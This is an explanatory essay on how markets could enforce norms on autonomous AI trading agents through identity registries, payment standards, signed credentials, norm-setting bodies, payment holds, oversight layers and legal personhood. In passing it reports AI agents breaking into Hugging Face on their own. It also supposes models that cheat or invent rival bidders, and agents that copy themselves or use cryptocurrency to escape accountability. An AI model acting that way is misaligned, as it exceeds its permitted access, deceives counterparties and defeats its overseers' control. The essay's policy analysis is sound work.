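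Developers can prevent freezing by letting agents learn from those around them, but this also makes the agents easier for a small group to tip. Fixed rules protect against tipping but make freezing more likely. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) suggests that agents should represent the reasons behind norms, so that they can tell progress from arbitrary change. A record of preferences would show that people stopped accepting slavery, but not that they had good reasons to. Representing reasons might help an agent follow the argument for paying small firms sooner, but someone would still have to judge that argument, because the firms that pay late have reasons too.

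Edelman and colleagues also warn that agents blind to norms could weaken the informal understandings and mutual expectations that sustain social order. They argue for this but don't measure it, though one of their examples shows how strict enforcement can cause such harm. An AI moderator that rigidly applies a ban on slurs may remove members of a minority who are reclaiming a word. People often change a norm by breaking it openly, and they need others to let some breaches pass while the argument continues. Software that immediately punished every breach would prevent them from changing norms this way.

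### Harm with no single author

Baronchelli asks who can remedy a harm that many agents produce together. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that a representative who makes an agreement with someone's authority binds that person, and Baronchelli thinks this describes an AI agent well. But each principal authorises only its own agent's bargains, so nobody authorises the standard terms and going prices that emerge from thousands of them.

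Baronchelli cites a study by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants tended to prefer products and papers described by AI, more than human judges did. A haulier that writes its pitches without AI could therefore lose orders across a whole market, even though no buyer had decided against it. If it complained to one buyer, that buyer could correct only its own agent. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Campaigners against late payment can name the firms that pay late, but the haulier would first have to show that a pattern exists, which would take records from many buyers who have no reason to share them.

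## Which institutions could enforce norms on AI agents?

A haulier that suspects buyers' agents are passing it over would need records from many companies to check, and those companies have little reason to share them. Several proposals would create institutions that serve a whole market by keeping records, tracing agents to their owners, ruling on doubtful conduct, or delaying deals until someone has reviewed them.

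Enforcement can fail because nobody notices a breach, nobody can trace it to a person, counterparties keep dealing with the offender, or the penalty comes too late to matter. Each proposal fixes one or two of these problems, and as of late 2026 most are still designs or drafts.

| Proposal | What it mainly repairs | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers that lead to a responsible person | Tracing the offender | A workshop design; payment companies are drafting related standards |
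| Certificates and signed trading records | Noticing breaches | Formats exist, but an early open registry proved easy to fool |
| Public bodies that tell agents what counts as a breach | Willingness to sanction | Proposal |
| Separate markets, payment holds and human checkpoints | Enforcement lag | Proposals and an experimental protocol |
| Limited legal personhood | Tracing, when an agent has no owner | Proposals in Argentina and Delaware |

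### Tracing an agent to a person

In 2026, OpenAI agents acting on their own broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and investigators eventually traced the attack to OpenAI. Hadfield and colleagues warn that the next attack may be harder to trace because someone may hide their tracks or an agent may run with nobody behind it. In August 2026, they held a workshop where 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry designed an identity system for agents.

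An agent would register with an independent registry, which would record the person or company responsible for it and issue a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Like a car's number plate, the identifier would mean nothing to strangers, but the registry could trace it to the owner. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive details and release them only through a proper legal process after the agent had caused harm.

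The registry would also keep a profile listing the AI models the agent uses, the tests those models have been through, whom the agent acts for and what it has permission to do. Counterparties would decide how much of this to check. A shop selling an agent a $20 lamp might check nothing, while a wholesaler with a $20,000 order could check whether the agent has authority to spend that much. The system needs no new law or government body, and companies could start building it from existing standards.

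Optional checks on trading partners keep small deals easy, but people may skip them in large deals too. In Milgrom and colleagues' model, traders asked the judge about their partners because only those who had asked could complain later. A marketplace could similarly refuse compensation to anyone who hadn't checked.

Privacy may also get in the way of reputation. In existing login systems, a "pairwise" identifier is different for each service a user logs in to, so services can't combine what they know about the user. If agents' identifiers worked like this, two buyers cheated by the same agent wouldn't know it was the same one. Word of the cheating could spread only through the registry, which would have to collect complaints and attach them to the agent's owner.

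An identity system also has to cope with agents that copy themselves or merge. Hadfield and colleagues want it to track each agent's ancestry, and to work whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Suppose an agent cheats on Monday, and its owner deletes it and carries on with a copy made on Sunday. The copy hasn't cheated anyone, but it has the same model and instructions and would probably cheat too. If the bad record belongs to the owner, deleting the agent doesn't remove it. Merging is harder, because a combined agent may have one ancestor with a clean record and another with a bad one. A cautious registry would give it the worse record, since owners could otherwise get rid of a bad one by merging.

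*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares systems like this to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer without retraining drivers. The paper also proposes linking agents to other people who share responsibility, such as a manager who reviews an agent's work or an insurer that covers its mistakes. An ID could connect an agent to any helpers it creates, so that it couldn't hide a harmful task by dividing it among them. But attackers could use leaked IDs to find agents worth hijacking, and people who can't act anonymously may be less willing to expose wrongdoing. Chan and colleagues therefore doubt that every use of agents should require identification.

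### What the payment industry is building

Payment companies have begun writing standards because they need to know whether a customer authorised an agent's purchase. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body known for passkeys (a replacement for passwords), announced two projects on 28 April. One covers how agents prove who they are and what they may do, and the other covers payments. According to its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the payments group is starting from systems contributed by Google and Mastercard, which it still has to evaluate and develop.

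FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, said in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (September 2026) that merchants and banks still need lasting proof of who deployed an agent and what limits its user set. He said users still need a way to withdraw permission at any time.

Other groups are working on overlapping rules. EMVCo, which manages the specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. The framework would let the companies that handle a payment see what the customer had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Meta, Walmart, Shopify, Stripe and others are developing a standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses*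 (2026) reports. No single standard is likely to win, according to PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026).

These standards would help establish whether a customer told an agent to spend $50 on boxes, but not whether the box supplier had ignored a court. Shikiar recalls that the American card industry adopted chips only after heavy fraud losses, years later than other countries. Banks and shops had a reason to fix card fraud eventually because they lose money to it, but they have no such reason to help an unpaid haulier.

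### Signed records and certificates

Even when an agent is easy to trace, its history may be unknown. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording that history in verifiable credentials, the digital equivalent of licences and certificates. For example, a marketplace could sign a statement that a seller has completed 500 deals. The seller's agent would store the statement, and a new buyer's agent would check the signature. The buyer would then only have to decide whether to trust the marketplace, whereas buyers in the open registry that Xiong and colleagues studied had to trust whoever had left a rating.

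But sellers hold their own credentials, and they have no reason to show one that records a breach. A seller that completed 500 deals and broke 50 others looks the same as one that completed 500 and broke none. Buyers therefore also need a list they can check without the seller's cooperation. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, and perhaps outlaw deals with unregistered agents.

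Issuers can be careless too. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checking. Research published in 2009 found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. Operators of untrustworthy sites have more to gain from a certificate, so they will be the most eager to get one if the issuer doesn't check.

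Agents are harder to certify than privacy policies because nobody can reliably guarantee how they will behave, and a certificate may go out of date as an agent keeps running. Certificates are therefore more dependable when they describe an agent's past behavior than when they guarantee its future behavior.

AI developers could notice breaches that no single buyer would. Hadfield and colleagues propose "model deployment cards", regular reports on how models behave after release, including how often they oversell or cheat. Developers already have most of the data and could publish it every quarter. A report might show that a model often invents rival bidders, even if every buyer thought their own deal was fair. Those buyers still wouldn't learn from the report who had cheated them, though, and a developer that reports on its own product may choose flattering measures.

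### Deciding what counts as a breach

An agent with a supplier's complete record would still have to decide whether the supplier deserves to lose business for paying a judgment late, or for still disputing part of it. Model specification institutions are proposed bodies that would answer such questions for agents. These could be citizens' assemblies, expert panels or online juries. Democratic procedures would determine who served, much as the law determines how courts select jurors, and AI companies would have no say.

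The members would write down the community's standards and produce examples that developers could use in training. They would also run an online service that agents could query while deciding what to do. A retailers' association might set up a voluntary institution whose standards include ignoring politicians who want members' agents to drop a supplier. A state could run another institution for questions of law and require agents to follow its answers.

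Suppose the packaging supplier offers a retailer 10,000 boxes at 90 cents each, and the next-cheapest supplier charges 95 cents. Before ordering, the retailer's agent asks a state-run service whether the packaging supplier has any unpaid court judgments. The service reports one that is four months old, with no appeal pending. The agent then checks the published standards, under which agents should not place new orders with a firm that has ignored a final judgment for more than 60 days.

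The supplier tells the agent that it has paid half and disputes the rest. The standards don't cover part payment, so the agent sends the question to the institution. A jury of people could answer it or, if the order is urgent, a model trained to predict what a jury would decide. The institution regularly gives real cases to juries to keep those predictions accurate. The answer here is that paying half isn't enough. The agent turns down the offer, explains why, and buys from the competitor for $500 more. Once the supplier pays the haulier in full, the service removes the judgment and agents can order from it again.

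An agent could use the same service only to stay out of trouble and still buy the cheaper boxes. The proposal would therefore give agents a duty to refuse to deal with violators, and that duty would itself be a norm.

The extra $500 is the main obstacle. The retailer would pay it to protect hauliers it may never meet, and it could switch to an agent that doesn't ask about court judgments. A law could remove that option, just as the law makes banks turn away customers engaged in crime. A voluntary institution could publish its list of members, so that each retailer knew how many other agents would also refuse. In Hadfield and Weingast's two-buyer model, a buyer joins a boycott only if it expects the other to join. Agents bound by a published rule would be much easier to predict than people.

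Voluntary institutions might also contradict one another. If one association allows 60 days for payment and another allows 180, only some buyers will boycott a supplier that pays after four months, perhaps too few to deter it. Competitors who agree on whom to boycott may break competition law. People also disagree about whether a supplier should lose a contract over some kinds of conduct, such as a salesperson insulting a racial group. A community could leave that choice to each buyer.

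### Slowing deals down

A boycott is little use against a cheat that has already taken the money and disappeared. Tomašev and colleagues look for ways to design markets that contain such damage. They call the markets where agents trade a "sandbox economy", which is permeable if trouble there can easily spread to the human economy. If agents spend ordinary money in ordinary markets, a crash like the one in May 2010 could hurt people directly. They expect a permeable economy to emerge by default. Sealing agents' markets off completely would stop trouble from spreading but make the markets useless, because agents have to buy things that people want.

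One compromise is to give agents their own currency, which they could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision and so only after a delay. The cheat in the earlier example makes 10,000 deals a day, gains 1 from each and disappears after a day. Suppose it has to wait two days to exchange its earnings, and half of its breaches are discovered by then. The market can then return 5,000 to the victims, but the cheat still leaves with 5,000, so the delay deters it only if most breaches are discovered in time.

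A marketplace could get the same effect without inventing a currency by holding ordinary payments for two days. Either way, honest sellers also wait for their money and may move to a market that pays at once. Tomašev and colleagues therefore treat separation as a collective action problem that no single company or regulator can solve.

They also propose three layers of oversight. In the first, software would monitor all deals and flag suspicious ones. In the second, software could freeze a payment or an account while it gathered evidence. In the third, people would review only the cases that were new, complicated or important. In a market with 10 million deals a day, the first layer might flag one in a thousand and the second might settle 95% of those. That would leave 500 cases a day for people to review, enough work for about 21 full-time reviewers if each case took 20 minutes. A crisis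 could easily overwhelm them if the software flagged many times the usual number of deals.

People can also check a deal before it happens. Chan and colleagues describe "oversight layers", which pause an agent when it seems to be making a mistake so that its user or a manager can decide what to do. *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* (McConvey, 2026) describes an identity-verification company's experimental protocol for recording that a person was present and approved a particular action. But people tend to trust automated systems too much, and somebody who has to approve 200 orders a day will probably stop reading them. Chan and colleagues doubt that AI companies will offer strict controls on purchases that earn the companies money.

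Websites could give agents a separate entrance, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. In an emergency, a site could close the channel without shutting out human customers. Agents that can use the ordinary site might ignore the channel, so the site would have to attract them, for example by letting them send more requests through it.

### Agents that a court could punish

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms somebody, the victim has nobody to sue.

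Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay the people it harmed, even if its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could likewise seize an agent's money or stop its software. They see legal personhood as a set of rights and duties that lawmakers can assign separately, so an agent could own money, sign contracts and be sued without gaining a vote, and without anyone having to decide whether it is conscious. The threat of a fine could also deter an agent that has its own money.

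One alternative is to require that a human or company be responsible for each agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which nobody could register an agent without a clear owner. An agent that became separated from its owner would lose its authority when its credentials expired or it failed to check in, and every participating service would then refuse it. Leibo and colleagues think a human sponsor won't be enough, because owners can die, hide or argue that they couldn't have foreseen what the agent would do.

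For ordinary trade, requiring agents to have owners seems better than making them legal persons. Most purchasing agents act for a known customer or company, and a legislature could make owners liable for harm they didn't foresee, as employers often are for what their staff do at work. Legal personhood makes most sense for agents without owners, but these would also be the hardest to punish. Cloud companies and banks can cut off an agent whether or not it is a legal person, because it needs computing power and usually a way to pay for it.

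Cryptocurrency would let an agent get around the banks, so Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers train agents not to use it without explicit human instructions. Giving agents legal personhood wouldn't remove the need for identity systems, because an agent could respond to a judgment by copying itself and starting again under a new name.

Personhood could also help owners escape responsibility. Leibo and colleagues cite the Roman *peculium* as a precedent. This was a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business, and it limited what the owner could lose. If a company gave its agent a fund of $10,000 and the agent did $50,000 of damage, the victims would be $40,000 short unless insurance covered the rest. Hadfield and colleagues share this concern and note that existing law on negligence, property and companies may be enough to hold somebody accountable.

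Lawmakers are considering legal personhood anyway. In Argentina, President Javier Milei has proposed a type of company that people would own but only agents would run, and Congress was considering the bill in August 2026. A similar proposal appeared in Delaware in July. Such companies could make it easier to sue over a broken contract, but they would have human owners, so they don't address the problem of an agent that outlives its owner.

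### When the enforcers get it wrong

Private companies are writing many of the rules so far. According to the FIDO Alliance, people from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair its group on agent authentication, and people from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments group. These companies have the expertise, and an open standard is harder for one company to abuse than a private one. But technical rules can determine who gets to trade. If a shopping platform admitted only agents approved by its own registry, it could use a ban to shut out a competitor. Competing registries would make this harder, especially if agents' owners could move their records from one to another. It would also help to let a body that the companies don't select define a breach, as model specification institutions would.

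A registry that can trace every agent could also reveal what each agent's owner reads, buys and sells. Tomašev and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A buyer's agent could prove that it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its budget. A supplier could prove that it has no unpaid judgments without revealing anything else about its past dealings. Traders in Milgrom and colleagues' model only needed to know whether a partner had unpaid judgments, so enforcement may require much less surveillance than it seems to.

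Shared records can also spread mistakes quickly. Gossip takes weeks to travel, and some buyers never hear it or don't believe it, which protects innocent firms as well as guilty ones. If every agent consults the same service and a clerk enters a judgment against the wrong company, that company could lose all its customers within minutes. A firm with sales of $5,000 a day would lose $50,000 in sales if the correction took ten days. Reliability scores like those that Ye and Steinhardt tested could limit malicious complaints, but they wouldn't catch a clerical error.

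Leibo and colleagues note that people accept judges' authority partly because they can appeal, and that an AI system making such decisions would need something similar. At the very least, the service should tell a firm what it is accused of doing and let it appeal to someone independent. Automatic bans could expire after a few days unless a person confirmed them. Agents could also at first stop new orders but complete existing ones. These safeguards would lengthen the enforcement lag, but that matters less if the market holds the money from suspicious deals.

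Software that applies a rule identically every time would punish even a supplier whose warehouse had flooded. Leibo and colleagues cite the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities manage shared resources better when they can choose between mild and severe penalties, and suggest that the most important purpose of a sanction may be to let the offender reform. An institution could allow victims to withdraw complaints, delete old breaches after a year or two, and keep minor ones out of the shared record so that buyers and sellers settle them privately. Juries could also excuse conduct that the written standards condemn. If they kept excusing the same breach, the institution would have good evidence that people no longer believed in the rule.
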